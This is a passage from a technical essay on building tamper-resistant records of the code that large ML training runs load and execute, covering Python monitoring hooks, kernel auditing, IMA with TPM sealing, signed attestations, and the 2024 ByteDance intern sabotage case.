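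The number and location of the ranks whose hashes differ from the rest suggest the cause. If only one rank differs, it probably hit a timing problem while importing a file. If eight ranks on one machine differ, that machine may have a different GPU driver or an outdated file cache. If a large group differs, starting at a particular rank number, someone may have saved an edit while the job was launching ranks in order.

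### Binding a run to a digest of its code

Some recent projects compute a digest of their code and attach it to everything the run produces. In *AcroMELD*, Abramov (2026) trained a model that finds missing form fields in PDF files. The run is identified by digests of the training data index, the model's specification, the pretrained checkpoint, the final configuration and the implementation. The implementation digest covers executable Python, shell and YAML files and the dependency lock files. Every checkpoint contains these digests.

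Abramov also used the digests to control access to a held-out test collection of 1,996 PDF files. The evaluation command could not open the files until the digests of the checkpoint, its settings and the completed training run had all passed validation. He then evaluated the model on them once. The digests make it hard to swap in a better checkpoint later without leaving a mismatch.

The implementation digest also distinguished between versions of the code. Abramov reports that one named commit reproduces it, while the checkout from which he published the paper gives a different digest because some dependencies had since changed. Without the digest, a reader with only the latest checkout would have had no sign that it wasn't the code behind the results.

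Because a commit is enough to reproduce the digest, the digest can't cover anything outside the repository. Lock files specify the package versions the project requires, not the bytes that Python loaded. In the invented run, a digest like this taken at launch would cover the edited `loss.py`, because it is computed from the files on disk. It would miss the stray `collate.py` and the compiled `kernels.so`. Abramov says the design doesn't make an experiment correct but does stop a checkpoint from silently drifting from its registered data or code. His repository is private, so outsiders can't yet check the digests.

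Guo (2026), in *Delayed Optimizer-State Transport Shapes Short-Horizon Training Decisions*, used run identifiers and file hashes to link each result of a study of small models to its training state, data order and implementation. He fixed the implementation before assigning the training histories he would use to confirm his findings, so that he couldn't adjust the code after seeing the results. He also stored the PyTorch version with each run. Some of the earlier records use version 2.13.0 and the later ones use 2.12.0, so a reader would be unlikely to guess the version from a record's date.

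Abramov and Guo each worked alone, and both used digests to make their own claims checkable. A lab could combine their method with a manifest. The launcher would compute the digest of the project's files before the job starts, so a reviewer can compare it with an approved version first. Once the imports finish, the ranks would add the digest of the code they loaded. Each checkpoint would contain both digests and the digest of the checkpoint it continued from.

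When a job resumes after a crash, it can compare its new manifest with the one in the checkpoint before training continues, so the researcher finds out at once if `loss.py` has changed. If the change was intentional, the new digest marks the step at which the new loss function took effect. Both uses depend on the job recording its digests accurately, which a lab can't take for granted unless it signs the manifests or stores them where the job can't edit them.

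## Which loaded functions actually ran?

A manifest of the hypothetical run would show that every rank loaded the edited `loss.py`, but the reviewer would still have to find out whether the training loop called the function the researcher edited.

Even a small program loads far more code than its author wrote. *noWorkflow*, by Murta, Braganholo and colleagues, examines a 39-line script that simulates the weather and draws a chart. The script's import lines name four modules, but it depends on 703. One run made 156,086 function calls, including calls between library functions. Finding out which functions ran requires making Python report calls as they happen, which can slow a job badly.

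### Reporting every call

Python has long had two ways to record which functions run, `sys.setprofile` and `sys.settrace`. Each takes a callback, a function that Python calls every time another function starts, even one that has already run. With `setprofile`, Python also calls it when a function returns, and includes compiled functions that Python code calls directly. With `settrace`, Python calls it only for Python functions, but also for each line if the callback enables this.

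*PEP 669* (Shannon, 2021), which proposes a faster replacement for `sys.settrace` and `sys.setprofile`, notes that programs commonly run ten times slower under a profiler or debugger. Both functions also monitor only the thread that calls them. PyTorch computes gradients for GPU operations in separate threads, so a callback set on the main thread won't report calls to a custom gradient function for those operations.

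In a training loop, nearly all of the reports are repeats. If a rank makes 20,000 Python function calls per step, it makes four billion in 200,000 steps, but a reviewer who wants to know whether a function ran needs only the report of its first call.

### noWorkflow and ProvBuild

noWorkflow is the fullest academic attempt at a record of this kind. Researchers at Fluminense Federal University in Brazil and New York University published it in 2014. A scientist types `now run script.py` instead of `python script.py` and changes nothing in the script.

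Before the script starts, noWorkflow parses its source and saves the text of each function it defines. It then saves the environment variables, the machine's details, and the name, version, path and source of every module that `modulefinder` can trace from the script. Murta and colleagues knew that a module could change while the script was running, but judged that this was very rare and that checking for it would add too much overhead. Rarity is a poor assumption for a training job that runs for weeks from a shared directory, where code is more likely to change during the run.

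While the script runs, noWorkflow uses Python's profiling interface to record function calls with their arguments, return values and times. It keeps only calls to or from functions that the scientist wrote, since few people could make use of all 156,086 calls. It also replaces Python's `open` function with one that saves each file's contents before and after the script uses it.

*noWorkflow* (2017), a later paper on the tool by Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, describes how to recover old code. noWorkflow names each saved file after a hash of its contents, so it stores identical files only once. The command `now restore 1` restores the files from the first run. If the scientist has edited the script since then, noWorkflow first saves the edited version as a backup run, so the edits aren't lost.

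Pimentel and colleagues warn that noWorkflow's records can grow considerably if a script has large loops. They suggest limiting the recording depth, or moving heavy functions into other files, because by default noWorkflow records calls only from the main script. Training code is mostly one large loop, and its interesting functions are usually in other files already.

The 2014 paper calls the overhead "not burdensome" but gives no figures. Hu, Joung and colleagues measured it in *Improving Data Scientist Efficiency with Provenance* (2020). They downloaded 92 data sets that included Python code from Harvard's Dataverse, a public research archive. Only 54 had both the scripts and their data, and only eleven scripts ran to completion. Those eleven took between 1.56 and about 30 times as long to run with noWorkflow as without it.

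Those figures leave out the time noWorkflow spent preparing and saving its records, which Hu and colleagues list separately. With that time added, the slowdown ranges from about 5 to 90 times. One script that normally finished in 20 seconds took 31 minutes. A training job would slow down less, because it spends most of each step in compiled code, but noWorkflow would also try to copy every dataset file and checkpoint that the job opened through Python.

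Hu and colleagues built ProvBuild, a tool that uses these records to shorten reruns. A user names the function she wants to change, and ProvBuild uses noWorkflow's record to find which later results depend on it. It then writes a shorter script containing only the code she needs to rerun, with stored values in place of earlier results. The short script ran between 1.8 and 39 times faster than the original when a change affected only the output format, but only 1.23 times faster on average when it affected an input. In a test with 21 people, debugging tasks took 340 seconds on average with ProvBuild and 423 without it.

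A reviewer could use the same kind of record to find which results an edited function could have influenced. A list of calls alone wouldn't show this. But ProvBuild doesn't trace dependencies inside libraries. It keeps all of the script's import lines because it doesn't work out which library functions the script needs.

### Recording only the first call

Shannon's replacement, `sys.monitoring`, arrived in Python 3.12. A tool selects events to monitor, such as `PY_START`, which marks the start of a Python function. The interpreter then rewrites the bytecode so that the instruction at the start of each function calls the tool's callback. If the callback returns `DISABLE`, Python stops reporting that event at that place, so later calls to the function run at close to normal speed.

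JetBrains, which makes the PyCharm editor, reported in *New Low-Impact Monitoring API in Python 3.12* (2024) that its debugger could run up to 20 times faster with this interface than with the old one. That figure is the vendor's best case. A first-call log should gain more in a long loop, because the callback runs only once per function, however many steps follow.

The following code writes one line the first time a process runs each function.

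```python
import json, os, sys, time

mon, TOOL = sys.monitoring, 3
fd = os.open(
    f"/var/log/pycalls/{os.uname().nodename}-{os.getpid()}.jsonl",
    os.O_WRONLY | os.O_CREAT | os.O_APPEND, 0o600)

def first_call(code, offset):
    row = [time.time(), os.getpid(), code.co_filename,
           code.co_firstlineno, code.co_qualname]
    os.write(fd, (json.dumps(row) + "\n").encode())
    return mon.DISABLE

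mon.use_tool_id(TOOL, "first-calls")
mon.register_callback(TOOL, mon.events.PY_START, first_call)
os.register_at_fork(after_in_child=mon.restart_events)
mon.set_events(TOOL, mon.events.PY_START)
```

Python's *sys.monitoring* allows six tools at once, numbered 0 to 5. Its documentation suggests numbers for debuggers, coverage tools, profilers and optimisers, which leaves 3 and 4 unassigned. The monitoring code belongs in `sitecustomize.py`, next to the audit hook. Shannon explains that switching events on takes little time before modules load, but can take hundreds of milliseconds in the middle of a long run.

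If a rank runs 10,000 different functions and each line takes 20 microseconds to write, the callbacks add 0.2 seconds to the whole run. At 150 bytes a line, 1,024 ranks would write about 1.5 GB in total.

The events apply to every thread in the interpreter, so the log includes custom gradient functions. It also includes module top-level code, under the name `<module>`. Python reports the code that runs, so if another module replaces a function, for example with `loss.cross_entropy = my_version`, the log lists `my_version` and the file that defines it. A digest of `loss.py` can't show this replacement.

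The log doesn't record how many times a function was called or when it last ran. If a job uses a second loss function for only part of training, the function's single entry shows when that part began but not when it ended. Calling `sys.monitoring.restart_events()` after each checkpoint makes Python report every function again the next time it runs, so the log has a separate list for each period between checkpoints. The call also restarts events that other tools in the process had disabled.

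Data-loading workers need the same treatment. A worker started with `fork` also inherits the list of code locations where reporting is turned off, so without the `register_at_fork` line the worker would not log any function the rank had already run.

A program that compiles new code at every step, for example by passing text to `exec`, adds lines each time, because each compilation creates a new code object and `DISABLE` applies to only one. A `def` statement inside a loop doesn't have this effect, since every function it creates shares the same code object. Training loops rarely compile code at every step, but this is worth checking in a short test before a long run.

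### Whether the edited line ran

A function can run without reaching the changed line. Suppose the researcher's edit to `cross_entropy` is inside an `if` block that runs only when the batch contains padding, and her data has none. The first-call log lists the function even though the edit had no effect.

Coverage tools, which developers use to find code that their tests never reach, can also show which loaded functions ran. Shannon describes how they can record each branch and jump once, return `DISABLE`, and then convert the result into a list of lines. Doing this for a whole training framework would produce a lot of data about code that nobody has changed.

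`sys.monitoring` can limit line events to particular functions. At launch, a job could list the files that differ from the commit. When `first_call` receives a function from one of those files, it could call `set_local_events` to turn on `LINE` events for only that function. A second callback would record each line number once. Shannon estimated that line events would increase the memory used by the affected code by about 40 per cent, which is negligible for a handful of functions.

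### Sampling a running process

All of these methods require setup before the run. Python 3.15 adds a profiler, *profiling.sampling*, that can attach to a process already running. It reads the process's memory from outside every 100 microseconds and records which functions are active. The job doesn't pause, and according to the documentation, the profiler adds no measurable overhead.

A function that appears in a sample ran, but one that never appears may have run too. Suppose a loss function takes 20 microseconds of Python time at each ten-second step, because it only queues work for the GPU. The profiler's default ten-second session would have about a one-in-five chance of catching it, and would almost certainly miss an evaluation that happens every 28 hours.

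The profiler also samples only the main thread by default, so it would miss the gradient threads unless the user passes `--all-threads`. It must run on the same minor version of Python as the job, and on Linux it usually needs administrator rights or a relaxed system setting, which researchers can't get on many clusters.

If a run is behaving strangely and nobody recorded its calls, sampling is the best option left. If a reviewer needs exact counts for a few steps, Python's *profiling* documentation recommends the new package's tracing profiler, `profiling.tracing`, which records every call. It can't attach to a running process, so she would have to use it in a short test run.

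### Work that Python can't report

Most of the arithmetic in training happens in compiled libraries and on GPUs. The `CALL` event reports each call from Python code to a compiled function, including the function's name, but not what runs inside it. For example, PyTorch's attention function runs one of several implementations depending on the inputs and the hardware, but the Python call is the same for all of them.

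GPU kernels are even harder to observe from Python, because Python only queues them and they run later on a different processor. PyTorch's own profiler lists operations and kernels, and a lab could save its output for a few steps. That output includes the kernels' names and timings but not their code.

The log can also miss Python functions that ran. `torch.compile` uses a feature that lets a library take over how Python runs a function, and Shannon warns that the interpreter can't control whether such a library respects monitoring events. `torch.compile` reads the bytecode of a function and of the functions it calls, and builds a single compiled program from them. If `cross_entropy` is one of the inner functions, Python may never start it in the normal way, and the first-call log may omit it. A job could also run a few steps with compilation switched off and save that log, where a function's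 absence would be stronger evidence that it didn't run.

Two recent changes narrow the gap a little. Since Python 3.13, compiled extensions can raise monitoring events, according to Python's *Monitoring C API*, but their developers have to add them. Python 3.15 also turns on frame pointers, markers in memory that let an outside tool follow a chain of compiled function calls back to where it began. They slow Python by between 0.5 and 3 per cent, according to Bite Code's newsletter *What’s up Python?* (2026), which says Netflix, OpenAI and Meta already used them. Linuxiac's *Python 3.15 Released with Faster JIT, Lazy Imports, and UTF-8 by Default* reports that they make system-level tracing tools on Linux more reliable. An outside tool can follow a call from Python into a library, as long as the library was also built with frame pointers.

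### The edited loss and the checkpoint

If the image included the first-call code, each rank's log would contain a line for `cross_entropy` with the path of the checkout's `loss.py`. The committed version of the function has the same name and probably the same line number, so the reviewer also needs the digest from the audit hook or the `get_data` wrapper. With both, she knows that the rank ran this function and which source text it came from.

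If the researcher had instead edited `focal_loss`, a function that her configuration never selects, it would not appear in any rank's list. The reviewer could ignore the edit if she had accounted for `torch.compile`. She couldn't ignore a change to a constant at the top of the file, such as a scaling factor, because Python runs that line at import and any function in the file may use the value.

When loading the checkpoint calls a Python function, `PY_START` reports it, even though the unpickler making the call is compiled code. `PY_START` doesn't report compiled functions such as `os.system`. `CALL` events miss this call too, because they cover only calls that Python code makes. The audit hook does record the shell command passed to `os.system`.

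`subprocess.Popen`, another way to run a command, is Python code, but the job has already used it to compile `kernels.so`. The log therefore already contains its first call when the checkpoint loads, and a second call from the checkpoint's instructions adds no entry. Calling `restart_events()` immediately before loading the checkpoint fixes this. During the load, the callback could also save the function's arguments, which are already set when Python raises `PY_START`, so the reviewer would have the command itself.

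## Can the code being recorded alter its own record?

A manifest, a first-call log and a tracker's snapshot all come from inside the training process. Python doesn't isolate modules from one another, so the code a lab wants to record can access the recorder's memory, functions and open files.

The code being recorded can alter its own record, usually by accident. For example, two libraries might each wrap `builtins.__import__` to log imports. When the first library finishes, it restores the function it saved before the second added its wrapper. This removes the second wrapper, and the second log stops without an error. A security team that suspects an intruder also has to allow for deliberate changes to the record.

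### What Python's developers promise about hooks

Dower (2022), in *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes*, added a warning to Python's documentation that malicious code can trivially disable or bypass audit hooks added from Python. He tells anyone who relies on a hook for security that they should at least add it from C before Python starts, and remove or closely monitor any module that can change arbitrary memory, such as `ctypes`.

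The warning followed a misunderstanding in 2021, when a hacking contest included a challenge built on audit hooks and people reported several issues from it to Python's security team. Core developer Victor Stinner (vstinner, 2021) replied that the hooks were not designed to confine code. Audit events cover only the operations that somebody thought to include, so an attacker can use any operation that was left out. He considered this perfectly fine as long as the documentation explained it.

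Heimes (2021) agreed. He wrote that hooks are for auditing and, when used correctly, can help people "capture and analyze an event post-mortem". He also wanted the documentation to mention that hooks might not run very late in the interpreter's shutdown.

That is roughly what a lab wants from a record of its training code, but a post-mortem needs evidence that survived the event.

A training job can't fully meet the documentation's minimum. A lab can add the C hook, but it can't remove every module that can change memory, because PyTorch itself imports `ctypes`, and any compiled extension can write to the memory of the process that loads it. The lab can only monitor such modules, which training jobs normally load.

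*PEP 551* (Dower, 2017), a withdrawn proposal that gives advice to administrators, describes `spython`, a stricter replacement for `python`. It adds a C hook before the interpreter starts, blocks all later hooks, accepts only a script file as its first argument and ignores environment variables. In the invented run, ignoring `PYTHONPATH` would make Python import the image's `collate` package instead of the `collate.py` in `/shared/tools`, and the batches might change without any error. `spython` can read its search path from a file beside the program, so a lab would need to add `/shared/tools` to that file before using `spython`.

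### Does the log catch the code that disables it?

Defenders of audit hooks reasonably reply that code must be loaded into the process before it can disable the recorder, and that the recorder logs the load. The code may then be able to stop the log, but one of the last entries will identify the module that did it.

Dower's priorities in PEP 551 fit this argument, since he ranks detecting attempts to bypass detection above detecting misuse itself. He also notes that such attempts often suppress some events but not others, so a log with `import` events and no `compile` events may need investigating.

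That clue needs adapting for a training job, because `spython` does not use cached bytecode and so compiles every Python file it imports. An ordinary job mostly loads cached bytecode, which raises `marshal.loads` instead of `compile`. A lab's script should therefore look for an `import` event that is not followed by `compile`, `marshal.loads`, or the second `import` event that a compiled extension raises. Failed optional imports and modules built into the interpreter leave the same pattern, so the script also needs a list of the usual cases to exclude.

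A hostile module can erase the record of its own import if the hook writes that record somewhere the process can still change it. Python raises the `exec` event and runs the hook to completion before running the module's first line, so the module can't alter anything the hook has already stored out of the process's reach.

| Where the hook puts each entry | What the new module could still remove | Main drawback |
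|---|---|---|
| A buffer in the process, emptied every few seconds | Everything since the last emptying, including its own arrival | A crash loses the same entries |
| A local file that the job's user owns | The whole file | The cluster may wipe the disk when the job ends |
| A logging service on the same machine, under another user | Nothing, unless it gains administrator rights | The entries stay at risk until the service forwards them |
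| A remote collector, without waiting for a reply | Nothing the network has already delivered | Some messages may get lost |
| A remote collector, waiting for confirmation | Nothing the collector has confirmed | The import waits, and stops if the collector is down |

The earlier sample audit hook writes to a local file owned by the job's user. It is useful for finding bugs but offers little protection against an intruder. Dower advises against local log files in production and recommends copying logs off the machine as often as possible. Sending the lines to a logging service that runs as another user would be an easy improvement. But if the intruder might become an administrator of the machine, an entry counts as evidence only once it has left the machine.

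Waiting for the collector's confirmation need not add much time, because the hook can send several entries together. It can hold a module's `import`, `open` and `marshal.loads` entries and send them with the module's `exec` entry, since none of the module's code has run at that point. If a message to the collector and back takes 0.2 milliseconds, a rank that logs 12,000 start-up events would wait 2.4 seconds in total if it waited after each event, but only 0.6 seconds if it waited once for each of 3,000 modules. For compiled extensions, the hook has to wait at the second `import` event instead. It also has to wait before the job starts another program.

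The collector has more work to do than any one rank. If 1,024 ranks each send 3,000 messages within a minute, it receives about 51,000 messages a second. A relay on each of the 128 machines could combine the messages from its eight ranks, but the entries would then stay on the machine a little longer before reaching the collector.

A lab also has to decide what happens when the collector is down. If the hook blocks imports, a thousand GPUs may sit idle until the logging server recovers. If the hook lets the job continue, an intruder who can interrupt the connection can run code without it being recorded. For ordinary research, I expect most labs would let the job continue, store the entries with a local service and raise an alarm. That seems reasonable as long as someone responds to the alarm.

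Even with immediate remote logging, the defenders' argument has gaps. When a run imports a compiled extension, the log records the library's name but not what its code does. Hostile code can also add false entries once it is running, because any code can raise an audit event with arbitrary arguments. A careful reviewer should therefore trust the log only up to the first module she can't vouch for, and treat later entries as possibly false.

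### Watching the process from the kernel

A process must go through the operating system's kernel to open a file, so an observer in the kernel can record the request without relying on Python. Ordinary code in the process can't edit the observer's log. But the log doesn't distinguish opening `loss.py` to run it from opening it to count its lines.

The Linux kernel's audit system sends a record to a logging service whenever a system call matches a rule set by an administrator. With a rule for program launches, it records `python train.py` with its arguments, user and process number. It also records the compiler that builds `kernels.so`, even when the build tool Ninja starts it, a launch the Python hook misses. If the checkpoint's instructions run a shell command, the same rule records the shell.

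For Python files, the administrator has to add a rule that records reads in particular directories, such as `/shared/tools`. The log then shows the path of `collate.py`, when it was opened and by which process, but no digest of the file. A rule on every file read would make those records hard to find among millions of reads from data loading. If records arrive faster than the logging service can accept them, the kernel may drop some, though it counts how many.

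eBPF tools are more selective. eBPF is a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, which checks that they are safe and then runs them when chosen events occur. Such a program can watch only the run's container and report only files whose names end in `.py`, `.pyc` or `.so`. It can drop events too if its buffer fills. If the tool gets a path from the kernel and then hashes the file itself, it has the same timing problem as a manifest made after the imports.

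Dower describes the general weakness of these tools as limited context. A monitor may correctly report that a program started listening on a network port, but not the program state that led it to do so. For the invented run, the kernel's log would contain the read of `/shared/tools/collate.py` but not the search path that made Python choose that file.

CPython's static probes, which are marked places in the compiled program where a tracing tool can attach, give an outside observer some of that context. In 2019 Dower and Heimes attached the Linux tool SystemTap to the `audit` probe in Python 3.8's library and printed the name of each audit event as it happened, with no hook in the process. The probe also passes the event's arguments, but as a pointer to a Python object, so the tool has to decode them itself.

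The probe exists only if the interpreter was built with the `--with-dtrace` option, so a lab should check that its own image has it. An administrator's tool keeps the log, which the job can't edit. But the probe fires from code inside the process, so a hostile module that can change the process's memory could interfere with what the probe reports from then on.

### Hashes in the kernel, sealed in hardware

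The Linux kernel can also hash files itself, using its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). When a process opens, maps or executes a file, IMA computes the file's digest and adds it to a list in the kernel's memory, a step called measurement. IMA can also compare the digest with an approved value and refuse access if they differ, which is called appraisal.

An administrator loads rules that determine which files IMA measures. According to IMA documentation's *IMA Policy*, the built-in `tcb` policy covers programs that the kernel executes, libraries that a process maps as executable code, and files that root, Linux's administrator account, opens for reading. If the invented run belongs to an ordinary user, IMA measures `fastopt`'s compiled parts and `kernels.so`, but not `loss.py` or `collate.py`. If the container runs as root, IMA also measures the Python files and every dataset and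 checkpoint the job reads.

A lab can write its own IMA rule of type `FILE_CHECK`, which applies when a process opens a file, according to the IMA documentation. The rules select files by properties such as the user or the file system, not by file extension, so a lab would need to keep its code on a separate file system to measure it without hashing petabytes of training data.

The list itself would be easy to edit for anyone who controlled the kernel, so IMA can seal it with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the machine. The chip has registers that software can extend but not set freely. When IMA adds record *i*, with digest *d*ᵢ, the chip replaces the register's value *P* as follows, where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end:

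*P*ᵢ = *H*(*P*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *d*ᵢ)

The register normally holds zero after a reboot. Each later value depends on all the records so far and their order. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, part of the IMA documentation, explains that IMA typically uses register 10 and that the chip can sign the register's value in a message called a quote.

A separate machine, the verifier, then requests a quote and the list. It starts from zero and applies the formula to each record in turn until its result matches the signed value, as the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* describes. If somebody has removed or changed a record, the values never match. strongSwan's *Integrity Measurement Architecture* concludes that if a TPM anchors the list, no software attack can alter it undetected.

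That conclusion assumes an unmodified kernel, since a modified one could skip the measuring. The first record in the list is therefore a hash of registers 0 to 9, which cover the machine's start-up. The verifier needs the expected values of those registers. Keylime, an open-source verifier, checks both the start-up state and the IMA list, but its *Attestation Security* cautions that the security of such a service depends heavily on how it is deployed. For its confidential virtual machines, which keep a customer's memory private from the cloud operator, Intel describes using registers provided by the processor instead of a TPM, an approach that requires changes to the kernel.

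IMA keeps one list for the whole machine, so the list alone doesn't show which run read a file. Struczynski (2020), in *ima*, wrote that IMA cannot tell whether a process belongs to a container. In 2022 Berger posted the fourteenth version of patches that would give each container its own IMA, but a lab shouldn't assume that its kernel includes them. IMA also normally adds a record only for file contents it hasn't already recorded. If yesterday's job on the same machine read the same `collate.py`, today's run adds no new record for it. A reviewer could use eBPF or audit system records to identify which process opened the file, and IMA's record to get its digest.

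The IMA documentation estimates that the list will hold 5,000 records at boot and perhaps 100,000 over time if the files rarely change, but millions if a measured file changes often. Until recently the records stayed in the kernel's memory. Mimi Zohar's June request to merge changes for Linux 7.2 (*integrity*, 2026) included a way to export records and then delete them from the kernel. According to the patch series *ima*, someone has to save the exported records and rejoin them for the verifier. An administrator can still delete them permanently, but the TPM's value will no longer match the remaining records.

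### Asking the kernel whether a file may run

Linux 6.14 lets an interpreter notify the kernel before it treats a file as code. Torvalds (2025) merged this feature in January 2025, in *Merge tag 'AT_EXECVE_CHECK-v6.14-rc1'*. The interpreter passes the open file to the `execveat` system call with the flag `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, and the kernel returns whether it would allow the file to execute, without executing it. The same merge connected this check to IMA, so that IMA can measure or reject a script.

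According to Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024), interpreters should request an executability check for every file that contains code, even on systems where they ignore the result. Administrators can log these requests to find out what enforcement would break before they turn it on. Two settings on the process control enforcement. One makes the interpreter refuse files that fail the check, and the other makes it refuse commands that a user types or passes as text. The check is a detective control until either setting is turned on, which makes it preventive.

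This would give the kernel the information it lacks about Python, but CPython doesn't make the request. Dower wrote in April 2019 that an earlier form of the flag might be a good future default for `io.open_code`, and Heimes (2020) planned a restricted Python program that would use it. Neither idea reached the standard interpreter. In the discussion thread *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a newcomer offered to add the check and was told that it wasn't currently being considered, because users would expect the support to be complete and the developers didn't have the staff to promise that. The reply suggested building an interpreter with a C audit hook instead.

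A lab that already has an open-code hook could add the request there, since the hook receives nearly every file that Python opens to run. The remaining obstacles are routine matters of kernel and C library support. Many clusters run kernels older than 6.14, although openEuler's *Script execution control* adds the check to that distribution's 6.6 kernel. glibc, the usual C library, has had a function for the system call since 2021. musl, a smaller C library common in compact images, still lacked one in June, when Soss (2026) proposed it in *add execveat syscall wrapper*.

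A program could also change the file after the kernel's check approves it but before the interpreter reads it. Salaün (2025), in *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed a flag to block writes during that interval. Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's file-system code, rejected the flag because it would let programs make arbitrary files unwritable, and argued that interpreters should solve the problem themselves.

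In the same discussion, Roberto Sassu, who works on IMA, explained how the gap affects measurement. If someone opens a file for writing after IMA has measured it, while another process is still reading it, IMA adds a "violation" to its list, and the verifier learns that the digest may be wrong. If the writer opens the file first, waits for IMA to measure the good contents through the new check, and then changes them, IMA adds no violation. Sassu proposed an extra test to close this gap. A lab that launches its jobs from write-once storage avoids the problem for those files, whatever the kernel does.

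### Collectors, signatures and silence

A collector is a separate service that receives records and that the recorded job can't edit. The simplest useful version runs on a machine that the job's user can't log in to. It accepts new entries and has no command for changing or deleting old ones. It marks each entry with the time it arrived, by its own clock, and numbers each process's entries consecutively. It identifies the sender from the network connection, not from a name in the message.

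The collector's administrators could still rewrite its storage. The collector can make this detectable by hashing each entry's digest together with the previous running value, as a TPM does. If it sends the latest value to another team every hour, its administrators can't change an older entry without producing a mismatch with that team's copy. The other team needs to store only 32 bytes an hour.

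A signed statement makes the record portable. in-toto is a project that defines formats for statements about how people produced a piece of software. In the in-toto attestation framework, a statement has a subject, which is the digest of some file, and a predicate, which contains the claims about it. The project's runtime-trace predicate is the closest published match for a training run. Its fields, as in-toto defines them, could hold the following for the invented run:

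| Field | Contents for a training run |
|---|---|
| `subject` | The digest of the final checkpoint |
| `monitor` | Which recorder the lab used, and its settings |
| `monitoredProcess` | The machine and the launch command |
| `monitorLog.process` | The programs that the run started, including the compiler |
| `monitorLog.network` | The addresses that the run contacted |
| `monitorLog.fileAccess` | The files that the ranks loaded, with their digests |
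| `metadata` | When the recording started and finished |

A single statement would have to describe 1,024 processes, so a lab might write a separate statement for each group of ranks with identical manifests and link the statements together.

Few tools fill in these fields so far. cicd-sensor, a tool that watches automated build jobs, produces a predicate based on this format. Its documentation, *Attestation predicate*, says that the industry has no settled standard for preserving such evidence and that the tool's own format will change. The predicate lists network addresses and rule violations but omits `fileAccess`, the most important field for a record of code, because the tool doesn't yet record files in enough detail.

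cicd-sensor also leaves signing to a later job, which is a good arrangement for training too. Sigstore's *In-Toto Attestations* shows how one command of its tool Cosign creates a statement from a predicate file and signs it with a key. If the training job can reach that key, hostile code in the job can sign a false statement that looks exactly like a true one. The collector should hold the key and sign after the run has ended. Its signature then establishes that the collector received these entries and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't make the entries true.

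Signatures and append-only storage don't help when entries never arrive. A log that stops at step 4,000 could mean that the job loaded no more modules, that the network failed, or that something disabled the hook. To help detect missing entries, each recorder sends a heartbeat, a short message at a fixed interval with the number of entries it has sent. The collector raises an alarm if a heartbeat is missing or its count differs from the collector's. If each of the 1,024 ranks and 8,192 data-loading workers sends one heartbeat a minute, the collector receives about 154 a second, which is a trivial load.

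The collector also needs an independent list of which processes should be reporting. For ranks, it can use the scheduler's list, which lets it detect a run where `sitecustomize.py` never loaded. Workers start and exit during a run, so the kernel's record of new processes is a better source for them.

The heartbeat thread should raise a test audit event with a serial number, so that the event passes through the hook on its way to the collector. A heartbeat that only confirms that the thread is alive can continue after the hook has stopped working. Test events detect accidental failures, which are the most common kind, but hostile code that has taken over the process could send convincing heartbeats. The collector should therefore also compare the hook's log with the kernel's. If the kernel's log shows rank 900 opening `/shared/tools/collate.py` and the hook's log has no entry for it, either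 a recorder lost the event or somebody tampered with the record. An intruder without administrator rights can't remove the kernel's entry.

### Who could falsify each record?

In the table below, "no" assumes that neither the job nor its user has administrator rights on the machine. Many training containers run as root, and some clusters give them extra privileges to reach GPUs and fast network cards. Hostile code in a container with enough privileges can do anything the machine's administrator can.

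| Record | The job's code | The user who launches the job | An administrator of the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker snapshot, or a manifest the process makes itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audit hook that writes to a local file | Yes, the whole log | Yes | Yes |
| C audit hook that waits for a remote collector | Only entries after the code starts running | Only by launching another interpreter, which leaves a missing log | Yes, except entries already collected |
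| Static probe, with a remote collector | Only events after the code starts running | Only by launching a Python without the probe | Yes, except entries already collected |
| Linux audit or eBPF log, with a remote collector | No | No | Yes, except entries already collected |
| Executability check, from a custom Python | Only requests after the code starts running | Only by launching another interpreter | Yes, except requests already collected |
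| IMA list without a TPM | No | No | Yes |
| IMA list with a TPM and a remote verifier | No | No | Not without a mismatch, if the verifier knows the correct start-up values |
| Statement signed by the collector | Not the statement, but it can supply false entries | Not the statement, but the same applies | Not the statement, but the same applies |

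## What would such records have shown in real incidents?

In 2024 an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, interfered with at least one colleague's training runs. It is the best-known case of an insider disrupting AI training, although the people involved still disagree about most of what happened.

### An insider at ByteDance

The story became public on 18 October 2024 through messages in WeChat groups. The messages alleged that hacked code had spread to more than 8,000 chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of dollars, according to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*. ByteDance confirmed the next day that it had dismissed the intern in August. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported that ByteDance called the alleged figures "seriously exaggerated". The company also denied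 any effect on its commercial projects, online business or large models.

According to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, an internal memo of 5 November alleged that the intern, surnamed Tian, had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its resources. ByteDance sued him that month for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The early reports of the suit rely almost entirely on the company's side. Mo and Goh, for example, took the sabotage allegation from a state-owned newspaper that cited an internal memo. Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* reports that an unnamed internal source told a Chinese newspaper that Tian had repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

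A Beijing court has since ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The outlet and IT之家, whose *挑战李飞飞* relays a Bloomberg report, both say that Tian also forfeits his internship pay. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of pay plus some of the company's legal costs. The judgment isn't public, so outsiders can't check these accounts.

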